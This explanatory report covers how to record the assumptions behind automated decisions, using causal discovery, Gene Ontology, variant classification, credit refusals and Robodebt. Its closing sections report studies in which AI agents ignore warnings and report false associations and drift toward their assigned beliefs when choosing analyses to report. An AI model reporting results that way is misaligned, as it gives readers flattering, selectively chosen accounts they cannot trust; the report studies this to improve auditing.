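The PC algorithm directed the arrows in rain → wet pavement ← lorry and wet pavement → slips from independence tests alone. Now the council adds an experiment. Each morning somebody tosses a coin, and a crew either hoses the pavement or dries it. After enough days to rule out chance, more people have slipped on the hosed days. The claim that wet pavement makes people slip now has two licences, and the conclusions depend on six assumptions between them:

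| Letter | Assumption |
|---|---|
| M | The Markov condition holds |
| F | The faithfulness condition holds |
| T | The independence tests gave the right results |
| N | There are no hidden common causes |
| K | Whether a day is on file does not depend on what happened that day |
| C | The coin alone decided which days were wet, and the crew changed nothing but the pavement |

#### Which claims need "no hidden common causes"?

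PC's general guarantee assumes N for the whole graph, but the arrow to slips doesn't need it, as we saw earlier. Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, set out two rules that work even with hidden common causes:

- **Blocking rule:** if two variables are associated but become independent once we take a third into account, the third affects at least one of them.
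- **Opening rule:** if two variables are independent but become associated once we take a third into account, the third affects neither.

Rain and the lorry are independent overall but associated among days when the pavement is in the same state, so wet pavement affects neither of them, by the opening rule. Rain and slips are associated, but independent given the state of the pavement, so wet pavement affects rain or slips, by the blocking rule. Since it doesn't affect rain, it must affect slips. This argument uses only M, F and T. PC's general guarantee would give a larger set that includes N, so the program drops the larger set.

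Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) reach the same conclusion in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, which examines graphs of this shape. For the other two arrows, they find that the tests show only that wet pavement causes neither rain nor the lorry's visits.

To conclude that rain wets the pavement, we also need N and K. Rain and wet pavement are associated. N rules out a hidden common cause, and K rules out an association that arises only from which days are on file. The lorry can't be a common cause because it is unrelated to rain. Slips can't be one either, since wet pavement would then affect rain through them. The only explanation left for the association is that rain affects the pavement.

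#### Why the experiment needs complete files

Versteeg and colleagues point out that randomisation does not guard against selective records. In their example, a laboratory grows cells for many generations, and the fastest-growing cells take over the sample. Two genes that both help cells survive can then look associated even if neither affects the other, and even after an experimenter switches one of them off.

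The council could have the same problem. If staff filed a report only when the crew had hosed the pavement or somebody had slipped, every unhosed day on file would include a slip, and hosing would seem to make the pavement safer. So the experiment's set is {C, K}.

The argument from the tests doesn't need K. If the files are selective, the opening rule says that wet pavement affects neither rain, nor the lorry, nor whether a day is on file. The blocking rule says that it affects rain, slips or whether a day is on file. Again, only slips are left. (No step here assumes that the graph is free of loops, because Versteeg and colleagues use versions of M and F that allow them.)

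#### The sets for "rain makes people slip"

This claim combines two others, so we merge their sets. "Rain wets the pavement" has one set, {M, F, T, N, K}. "Wet pavement makes people slip" has two sets, {M, F, T} and {C, K}. Merging the first claim's set with each of these gives {M, F, T, N, K} and {M, F, T, N, K, C}. The program drops the second because it contains the first.

Joining the two arrows also requires an assumption, because a cause can affect the middle variable without affecting the last one. For example, rain might turn damp pavement into soaked pavement, which doesn't affect slipping if all that matters is whether the pavement is dry. Faithfulness (F) rules this out and is already in the set of assumptions.

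| Claim | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Wet pavement does not cause rain | {M, F, T} |
| Rain wets the pavement | {M, F, T, N, K} |
| Wet pavement makes people slip | {M, F, T} and {C, K} |
| Rain makes people slip | {M, F, T, N, K} |

The experiment is probably the council's best evidence, but it does not support the last claim. The link from rain to the pavement still depends on the tests.

### Withdrawing one assumption at a time

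A meteorologist now tells the council that damp air may bring both rain and condensation on the ground, so the council stops accepting N. "Rain wets the pavement" loses its only set of assumptions. The weaker claim, that wet pavement doesn't cause rain, remains. Graphs that allow hidden causes mark this with a small circle at the rain end of the arrow, which leaves open whether rain is a cause. "Wet pavement makes people slip" keeps both of its sets.

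If the council instead doubts faithfulness (F), the set {M, F, T} no longer supports the claim about wet pavement, which then rests on the experiment alone. The tests aren't enough without F. Rain, the lorry and some hidden factor could all affect slips directly, in exactly the proportions in which they affect the wetness of the pavement. Wetness would then track their combined effect exactly, so the tests would give the same results even though drying the pavement would prevent no falls.

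| Assumption withdrawn | Rain wets the pavement | Wet pavement makes people slip | Rain makes people slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no hidden common causes) | Falls | Stands on tests and experiment | Falls |
| F (faithfulness) | Falls | Stands on the experiment | Falls |
| K (complete files) | Falls | Stands on the tests | Falls |
| C (a sound experiment) | Stands | Stands on the tests | Stands |

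A single list of assumptions for the whole run wouldn't be enough to build this table. It would contain all six letters, and when N failed, the council would have to either withdraw every conclusion or guess which ones depended on N.

A separate list of assumptions for each claim is better but still not enough, because it doesn't show which assumptions are needed together. The claim "wet pavement makes people slip" needs either M, F and T or C and K, so it still stands if any one of the five fails. But its list would be M, F, T, C and K, the same as if it needed all five and any one failure would undermine it.

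The sets can also be finer. T stands for several test results. The argument above used the ones about rain and slips, but the ones about the lorry and slips would work equally well. If each result had its own letter, the claim would have two sets from the tests, and one wrong result about rain and slips would not remove both.

### When the evidence conflicts

If a large experiment had found that hosing made no difference, the tests would still support the claim that wet pavement makes people slip, and the experiment would support the opposite. M, F, T, C and K couldn't all be true, so de Kleer's program would record them as a contradiction. It would keep both claims, each with its own set of assumptions, and drop only the sets that contain all five. This is a sensible way to store a dispute, but the council can't use it to decide which claim to believe.

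Some programs choose which results to keep when independence tests conflict. *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) uses a technique called assumption-based argumentation. Every possible arrow and every independence is an assumption that the program can give up. Rules determine which assumptions defeat which others; for instance, an arrow between two variables defeats the assumption that they are independent. The program looks for a set of assumptions that defeats every assumption outside it and none inside it. Each such set describes one causal graph.

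When no graph fits all the results, the program discards the weakest until a graph fits the rest. Li and Russo's method resolved the conflicting tests on education and race in the same way.

#### Finding the cheapest repair

Dropping the weakest test results first can discard good ones unnecessarily. In *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery*, Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) assign a penalty for dropping each result, with higher penalties for clearer results. Their program then finds the set of results to drop that has the lowest total penalty.

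Suppose the penalties for dropping four results are 5, 10, 15 and 20, respectively. The first three can't all be right, and the fourth is impossible on its own. Any repair has to drop the fourth and at least one of the others, so the lowest total penalty is 20 + 5 = 25.

The paper compares the two strategies on simulated data about education, race, occupation and income, where 5 of the 14 test results are wrong:

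| | Weakest first | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Correct results dropped | 2 | 0 |
| Correct arrows found | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong arrows found | 2 | 0 |

The minimal repair still missed the direct arrow from education to income because it kept the incorrect result that education and income are independent given occupation.

For each result the program drops, it can show a set of conflicting results in which it kept all the others. For example, it dropped the result that education and occupation are independent given income. It kept the results that education and income are independent given occupation, and that education and occupation are associated. The two independences together would imply that education and occupation are unrelated, which contradicts their association.

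A user can insist on keeping a dropped result, and the program then finds the repair with the lowest total penalty that keeps it. In this example, keeping the result would raise the total penalty from 2,040 to 2,070, so the decision to drop it was close. The result is false, however, so the user would be wrong to insist on it. Russo and colleagues guarantee that the new graph will satisfy the user's demand, but not that it will be closer to the truth.

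In experiments on graphs of up to six variables, all 742 such requests led to a consistent repair. The new program kept more correct test results than the older one on all seven datasets in the main comparison. Two standard algorithms often found more accurate graphs, but one of them, a version of PC, returned a graph that agreed with all of its own test results in only 80 of 400 runs. Although the largest graphs had only eight variables, 32 of the new program's 400 runs reached the time limit before it could prove that its repair was optimal.

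*Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026) treats test results as graded evidence, so the program weighs each result instead of keeping or dropping it. That may suit noisy data better, but the final graph need not satisfy any particular result, which makes it harder for an auditor to identify what supports an arrow.

Russo's programs can drop test results but assume N and F. A list of dropped results therefore can't replace the assumption sets, because it wouldn't show which arrows to withdraw if N failed.

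### Withdrawing a claim without erasing it

De Kleer advises against deleting a claim when it falls. Deletion is the simplest response, but it is slow because the program would have to recompute the sets of everything derived from the claim. If the claim had helped to establish a contradiction, deleting it could affect every set in the system.

De Kleer's alternative is to give each step that might need retracting an extra assumption, roughly "this step is sound". To retract the step, the program records that this assumption is false. It then removes every set containing that assumption from the claims that need the step, but keeps the step itself on file. This suits a step that has turned out to be wrong. If the doubt may be temporary, it seems better to take the assumption off the list of accepted ones and leave the sets alone, so that the claims can be restored without recomputation.

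Keeping the old claim also matters for accountability. Yin and colleagues propose a log that only grows, so a corrected claim stays on file. A program computes the list of accepted claims from the log instead of storing it separately, so it can also compute what the list was on any earlier date.

The council's log might look like this:

| Date | Entry added | Causal claims that stand afterwards |
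|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Independence tests; PC directs the arrows | Rain wets the pavement; wet pavement makes people slip; rain makes people slip |
| 14 April | Coin experiment adds {C, K} to the second claim | The same three |
| 6 May | N withdrawn after the meteorologist's comment | Wet pavement makes people slip |
| 2 June | N accepted again: sensors found no condensation, and a review found no other common cause | All three |

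The entry for 6 May should also record why each claim fell. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) distinguishes the point where a conflict starts from the arguments that merely depend on that point. Here the meteorologist challenged N, and "rain makes people slip" lost its support without anyone producing evidence against it. Its status should therefore be "unsupported since 6 May" rather than "refuted".

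If the council ordered extra grit in April for rainy days, an auditor can see that the claim behind the order was in force at the time and which assumptions it relied on. An order placed on 20 May would need another justification.

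## How do other automated pipelines record the grounds for each decision?

Biologists, medical laboratories, lenders and welfare offices record the grounds for individual decisions, sometimes for millions of them. Not all of these decisions are causal claims, and none of the records is as strict as a satisfiability solver's proof log. But people have used these records for years, so we can see what happened when some of the grounds turned out to be wrong.

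### Gene Ontology's evidence codes

Gene Ontology is a public database of what genes do. Each entry, called an annotation, links one gene to one function, location or process, and carries a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists more than twenty codes, including these:

| Code | Name | What supports the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Direct assay | An experiment that measured the function or location itself |
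| IMP | Mutant phenotype | An experiment that compared altered and normal versions of the gene |
| IEP | Expression pattern | Observations of when or where the gene is active |
| IBA | Biological ancestor | Experiments on related genes, plus a curator's model of how the gene family evolved |
| ISS | Sequence or structural similarity | Resemblance to a gene whose function is known |
| IEA | Electronic annotation | A program's rule, with nobody reviewing the individual result |

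The Gene Ontology evidence codes IMP (inferred from mutant phenotype) and IEP (inferred from expression pattern) differ roughly as intervention differs from observation. A gene that is active while a wound heals may help the wound heal, or may just respond to the damage.

Anyone can look up a Gene Ontology annotation, its evidence code and its source. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, drawn from more than 185,000 papers. Readers generally cannot trace an electronic annotation back to an experiment, so they can only judge the method that produced it, such as a rule that gives a function to every protein with a certain sequence pattern.

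#### How reliable is each code?

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated that 49 per cent of curator-approved annotations based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13 to 18 per cent of other curator-approved annotations. Similar genes tend to have the same annotations, and errors reduce this agreement. The team added known numbers of errors, measured how quickly agreement fell, and used that rate to estimate how many errors were already there. The data are from 2006, and the method depends on a guess about how well error-free annotations would agree.

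Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, waited for later experiments to settle the matter. They took the annotations on file in January 2008, looked at what had happened to them by January 2011, and calculated

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed).

The averages excluded annotations that nobody had confirmed, rejected or removed. They were 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for those that curators had approved without direct experimental evidence. Most of the gap came from one code, "reviewed computational analysis". The database had dropped many mouse annotations with this code because of doubts about some of the papers behind them. Without that code, the curators' average rose to 0.58, not much higher than the average for electronic annotations.

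*A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (2025) presents 68,667 annotations, each traceable to experiments, covering 82 per cent of human protein-coding genes. To estimate their reliability, the team checked an earlier version against later experiments, which confirmed 2,354 annotations. Curators had removed another 4,809 in the meantime, and the estimate depends heavily on why. If every removal counts as an error, reliability is 2,354/7,163, or 33 per cent. But when the team reviewed 500 of the removed annotations, only 7 were wrong and another 20 were uncertain. Most of the rest were correct but redundant. Scaled up to all the removals, this gives between 67 and 260 real errors and a reliability of 90 to 97 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because biologists seldom publish the finding that a gene lacks a function.

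The wiki edition of the *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* rules out using the codes as a quality score, since a good method can be badly applied or misread in a particular paper.

#### Correcting an annotation and everything derived from it

One error in the human set concerned the gene CPT1C. Two closely related genes make enzymes that work in mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. In the curators' model, CPT1C had inherited the same function from a common ancestor, but experiments showed that its protein is located elsewhere in the cell and has a different function. When curators find such an error, they correct the model of the gene family, which also changes the annotations derived from it. A monthly update also removes any annotation that has lost its experimental support. These steps apply the withdrawal procedure from the previous section to tens of thousands of claims.

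A mistake can spread through the same links. According to *Term Matrix*, which describes a quality check for the database, one faulty rule can assign a false function to every gene with a certain feature. Correcting the rule can then fix hundreds or thousands of annotations at once.

Aleksander and colleagues report that the project's database also leaves out AI predictions of gene function from sequence because they are not yet precise enough.

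### Classifying a genetic variant from its codes

Medical laboratories have to decide whether a variant in a patient's DNA causes disease. Most follow the ACMG/AMP criteria, which two professional bodies, one for medical genetics and one for molecular pathology, published in 2015. *Taming the genome* explains that laboratories using these criteria give different weights to different kinds of evidence and place the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

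Each criterion has a code. Suppose a child has an inherited disorder, and a laboratory finds a variant that cuts short the protein from a relevant gene. The laboratory records three codes:

| Code | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PVS1 | The variant probably stops the gene working, and losing this gene's function is a known way to get the disease | Very strong |
| PM2 | The variant is absent from people in comparison databases | Moderate |
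| PP5 | A reputable source calls the variant pathogenic, but the laboratory can't see the evidence | Supporting |

Fixed rules combine the codes into a classification. Under the 2015 version, a variant that meets one very strong, one moderate and one supporting criterion is pathogenic, so the child's result is "pathogenic".

Now suppose some of the grounds fail. ClinGen, a US-funded programme that refines the criteria, has since withdrawn PP5, as *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* notes. A larger database might later show that the variant is fairly common in healthy people, which would remove PM2. Anyone with the list of codes can work out the consequences:

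| Codes that still hold | Class under the 2015 rules |
|---|---|
| PVS1, PM2 and PP5 | Pathogenic |
| PVS1 and PM2 | Likely pathogenic |
| PVS1 | Uncertain significance |

The second change matters more to the family because a pathogenic or likely pathogenic result usually leads to medical action, while an uncertain one usually postpones it. (A variant that is common enough in healthy people would also receive benign codes.) The record also needs to include the version of the rules, since ClinGen has changed how several criteria work.

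#### How often do laboratories agree?

*Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* compiles several comparisons between laboratories. In the table below, a "broad" disagreement means laboratories differed over whether a variant was pathogenic, uncertain or benign, counting the "likely" classes with the definite ones. A "medically significant" disagreement means one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another didn't.

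| Comparison | Variants | Broad disagreement | Medically significant disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 research-consortium laboratories, 2016 | 99 | 41%, then 14% after discussion | 22%, then 5% |
| 8 research-consortium laboratories, 2020 | 158 | 29.8%, then 10.8% | 11%, then 4.4% |
| 41 clinical laboratories, 2018 | 24,445 | 15.4% | 2.7% |

The studies chose their variants differently, so the rows don't show a trend. In both consortium studies, discussion resolved more than half of the disagreements. The codes probably made this easier, because two laboratories can compare their lists and find the criterion they disagree on.

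*An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, which covers laboratories in China, distinguishes mistakes in choosing codes from mistakes in combining them. All the laboratories claimed to follow the criteria, yet for three of seven variants some chose a pathogenic class and others chose "uncertain". The listed codes failed to support the chosen class in only 11 of 335 assessments. A simple program could catch those 11, because the rules for combining codes are fixed, but it couldn't settle most of the disagreement, which arose earlier, when laboratories decided which codes applied.

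Of the codes in the example, PVS1 comes closest to a causal licence with a stated assumption, because it requires the laboratory to know that losing the gene's function causes the disease. If the disease instead comes from an overactive version of the protein, a variant that destroys the protein may be harmless.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the main reasons, stated specifically, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The rule is in Regulation B, which implements a law against discrimination in lending. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough.

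Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and requires 200 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Debt compared with income | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 225 |

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose its reasons for a refusal in more than one way. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed, which in this case are time in job (25 points short) and debt (15 points). Or it may compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which gives payment history (35 points) and time in job (20 points). Both lists describe the same refusal by the same model, so a useful record would also name the comparison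 group.

The choice is harder with a machine-learning model because one factor's effect can depend on the others. The lender first has to decide how to divide the score among the factors.

#### Why a reason code isn't a causal claim

"Time in current job" means only that this factor lowered the applicant's score, although it looks like an explanation of why the applicant is a bad risk. The model may use it because people with settled lives tend both to keep their jobs and to repay their loans. If so, an applicant who stays in a job they hate for another three years will get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay.

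The reasons also don't show what would change the decision. If the applicant's time in job had earned the 45 points typical of people who barely passed, the total would be 185, still too low to pass. Raising the debt score to 65 points as well would bring the total to exactly 200.

The applicant can therefore check only part of the decision. An applicant with six years at the same employer will notice that "time in current job" can't be right and can ask the lender to correct the file. But the notice omits the points and the comparison group, so the applicant can't tell whether the correction should reverse the refusal.

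#### The rules in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, but the official advice on how this duty applies to AI is no longer in effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued two circulars. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* summarises the first as requiring precise reasons even when the lender's own model is too complex to interpret. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), barred lenders from picking reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form if those reasons don't match the real ones.

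The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with other guidance, for a total of 67 documents according to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the bureau gave general grounds, mainly that guidance should be necessary and reduce the burden on companies, and said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation the guidance interprets.

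Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The new rule drops the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to overturn the rule.

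A trade article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new circular on AI from May 2026. The article's description of the circular closely matches the withdrawn one from 2022, so a lender should find the official text before relying on the new circular.

Regulators will also see fewer of the reasons lenders give for refusals. A separate 2026 rule removes these reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Individual applicants can still get their reasons, but regulators will find it harder to spot a lender that gives thousands of businesses the same doubtful reason.

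### Robodebt: one assumption behind thousands of debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. These benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread this income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

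Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she has no work. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. (The real rates were different.) She correctly receives 13 × $600 = $7,800.

Her annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × 800 = 200 dollars. The scheme therefore calculates that she received 400 dollars too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes 5,200 dollars, when she actually owes nothing.

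The annual total can't show how much this woman owes. A person who worked steadily all year and hid it could have the same total, and the scheme was meant to detect such people. If she had secretly earned 1,400 dollars or more in each fortnight on benefits, she would owe all 7,800 dollars. The total is consistent with any debt from zero to 7,800 dollars, much as the medical records in the earlier drug example were consistent with both benefit and harm.

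A certificate for her debt could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The government overpaid her by 5,200 dollars |
| Licence | The benefit formula, applied to her income in each fortnight |
| Data | Annual income of 26,000 dollars; her own fortnightly reports |
| Assumption | She earned the same amount in every fortnight |
| Who supplied it | The designers of the scheme |
| Precondition test | Her reports show no income in the fortnights on benefits: conflict |
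| Status | Undecided until somebody has seen her payslips |

The conflict in the sixth row means that the department needs more evidence before it can claim a debt, though it doesn't prove that her reports were honest. The scheme treated the conflict itself as the debt. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes social-policy professor Peter Whiteford's analysis of the government's data. For many people, the "overpayment" came from the difference between averaged and reported income, as he had warned in 2017. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he adds that the assumption fits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

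#### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The report's summary states that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on the day the commission reported, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Holmes also found remarkably little interest within government in whether the scheme was legal.

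Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The commission made 57 recommendations. One was to set up a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

The people affected could check the calculation, but they often needed old payslips to disprove it, and some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people appealed and won, but this cancelled only their own debts, and the scheme kept applying the averaging assumption to everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. According to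 APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019.

### What European law requires

Two European laws bear on such records. One concerns logs, and the other concerns explanations to the person affected.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or their eligibility for public benefits. Article 12, which AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* quotes, requires these systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". This duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 2026, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the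 new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education, credit assessment or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Like the dental agent's log, a log of this kind need not include the assumption behind a decision. A log of Robodebt could have listed every averaging calculation without recording that people's incomes vary. Article 86 of the Act goes a little further by granting a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

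#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found her a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

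An expert for the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice instead requires the firm to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

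For the applicant in the credit example, such an explanation might be, "With 25 more points for time in your job and 15 more for debt, we would have accepted you." That is more useful than a list of two reasons. It is a causal claim about the scoring model and doesn't imply that changing jobs less often makes anyone more reliable.

The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the protected information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment doesn't allow Austrian law's general rule against access in such cases.

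This suggests two versions of a certificate. The customer gets a short one that she can use to challenge the decision, and a regulator gets the full one and can check that the two agree. That check was needed in this case because the explanation contradicted the actual assessment.

### What carries over to causal claims

| Pipeline | Recorded for each decision | Who can check it | What happened when a ground was wrong |
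|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | Kind of evidence and its source | Anybody | Curators corrected the source, and updates carried the change to derived annotations |
| Variant classification | Codes for the criteria met | Other laboratories | Laboratories compared codes and resolved many disagreements; ClinGen withdrew a weak criterion |
| US credit refusals | Principal reasons | The applicant, in part; regulators and courts | An applicant can dispute a wrong fact but can't see its weight |
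| Robodebt | Averaged income and the resulting debt | The person affected, with old payslips; tribunals | Tribunals rejected individual debts while the scheme continued |

Gene Ontology's approach would suit a system that learns causal graphs. If every arrow carried a code for the theorem or assumption behind it, later experiments would gradually show which grounds are reliable. Suppose experiments confirm 45 of 60 arrows that rest on the linear non-Gaussian theorem and 20 of 40 that rest on a language model's opinion. The confirmation rates would be 75 and 50 per cent, and guessing would also achieve 50 per cent if the only question was the arrow's direction. Researchers choose which arrows to test, so these rates might not hold for the rest. The system would also have to record why it withdrew each arrow, so that readers could distinguish false arrows from redundant ones. Otherwise, the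 same history could again look either 33 or 97 per cent reliable.

A causal system could borrow the fixed link between grounds and conclusion from the variant criteria. Each licence needs a known list of assumptions, so a program can reject a frontdoor certificate that lists only two of the three it needs. A program could have caught the 11 faulty classifications in China in the same way. People can then focus on whether the listed assumptions are true.

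Credit refusals show the need to label what a claim is about. The same need arises when an AI agent reports that exercise was the main reason it predicted a patient's recovery. This report describes the agent's prediction, so a certificate for the claim that exercise helps patients recover would need its own licence.

Robodebt is the hardest case to fix with better records. If every debt had listed "equal income in every fortnight" as an assumption, the first tribunal to reject it could have identified every other debt that relied on it. But officials already knew how the scheme worked, and listing the assumption would not have forced them to stop. When an assumption supports many decisions, the record should therefore name a person who must suspend them if a court, an expert or a test rejects the assumption, and set a deadline for the suspension.

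## What can a complete record still fail to show?

Records have limits even when people act on them promptly, which didn't happen with Robodebt. Some of these limits matter more now that an AI agent can run a hundred analyses in minutes.

### A valid argument from a false premise

A certificate can pass every formal check and still report an effect with the wrong sign, as one of the back-pain clinic's two certificates did. A sceptic might ask what a certificate adds if a person still has to find out whether its premises are true.

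A certificate that lists the assumptions behind a causal claim shows a person who disagrees where to look. If the clinic publishes only "referral lowers the recovery rate by 20 points", a doctor who disagrees has to guess how the analyst got there. If the certificate also lists the assumption that nothing influenced both who got a referral and who recovered, the doctor can refute it by pointing out that the clinic refers the severe cases.

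This works only if the false premise is on the list. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, examined ten studies from a leading management journal. AI agents listed the defensible choices in each analysis, such as which observations to include, and re-ran it under every combination that passed a validity check. The published texts mostly didn't mention the choices that could most easily overturn the conclusion. One study had analysed only a subsample chosen by something the treatment could have changed, much like adjusting for pain that staff measured after physiotherapy. (AI agents also decided which choices were valid, so some of these verdicts may be open to dispute.)

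A form with fixed fields helps, but it can miss decisions that affect the conclusion. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an attempt to sort AI analysts' decisions into a fixed set of types. About a third of 1,120 decisions didn't fit, and in one example a decision outside the set changed the conclusion. A certificate therefore needs space for choices that its designers didn't foresee.

### A passed test may mean little

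The dental practice's certificate reports a test on previous appointments, which the texts couldn't have affected. Patients who got a text had attended 0.4 points more often than the others, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.3, which includes zero, so the test passed. A pass is more reassuring when the test has more *power*, the probability that it detects a violation of a given size.

Suppose the receptionists did favour reliable patients, and the true gap in previous attendance was 2 points. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.97 points (1.9/1.96). The test raises an alarm only if the measured gap is more than 1.9 points from zero. With a true gap of 2 points, this happens 54 per cent of the time, so the test would miss the problem almost half the time. It would do worse in a smaller practice:

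| Patients | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 2-point gap | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.97 | 54% | Over 99% |
| 1,500 | 1.94 | 18% | 73% |
| 375 | 3.88 | 8% | 25% |

A 5-point gap could account for the whole estimated effect of the texts, but with 375 patients the test would miss a gap that size three times out of four. So practices with little data are the most likely to report that their assumptions passed.

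The remedy is to report the interval as well as the verdict. The dental certificate includes the interval, so a cautious reader can subtract 2.3 from the estimated 5 points and ask whether an effect of 2.7 would still justify the texts. But more data doesn't help if the test checks the wrong condition, which is partly why several of Uehara's tiers committed to wrong directions.

An agent may also notice a warning and carry on. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 identifies a few outliers, fits a straight line anyway and reports a highly significant association. A test that uses only the ranks of the values is much less affected by outliers, and it finds no significant association. The run's record would contain both the warning and the false discovery. A gate that blocks a commitment until somebody has dealt with each warning could have prevented the false discovery.

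### One reported analysis out of many

Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the agent gets one and writes a certificate for it, the data are real and the arithmetic is correct. But a reader who sees only the certificate doesn't know about the other 19 tests, and so has no reason to demand a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which would bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5 per cent.

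The trace therefore has to include every analysis the agent ran, including repeated runs and abandoned analyses, with its result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models' analyses differed between runs with identical settings, so a user could rerun an analysis until it gave the answer they wanted. If a language model labelled the data, the trace should also include the labelling settings the researchers tried. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that choosing among such settings can produce false conclusions, in addition to the risk from choosing among analyses.

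#### What agents do with the freedom to choose

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, logged everything that 160 AI agents tried. Each agent got a dataset, a question on which researchers disagree (for example, whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state), and a short statement of what it believed about that question. All were instructed to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then picked one to report.

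In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they searched, and grew again when they picked a model to report. On the immigration question, the final gap was 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the team shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

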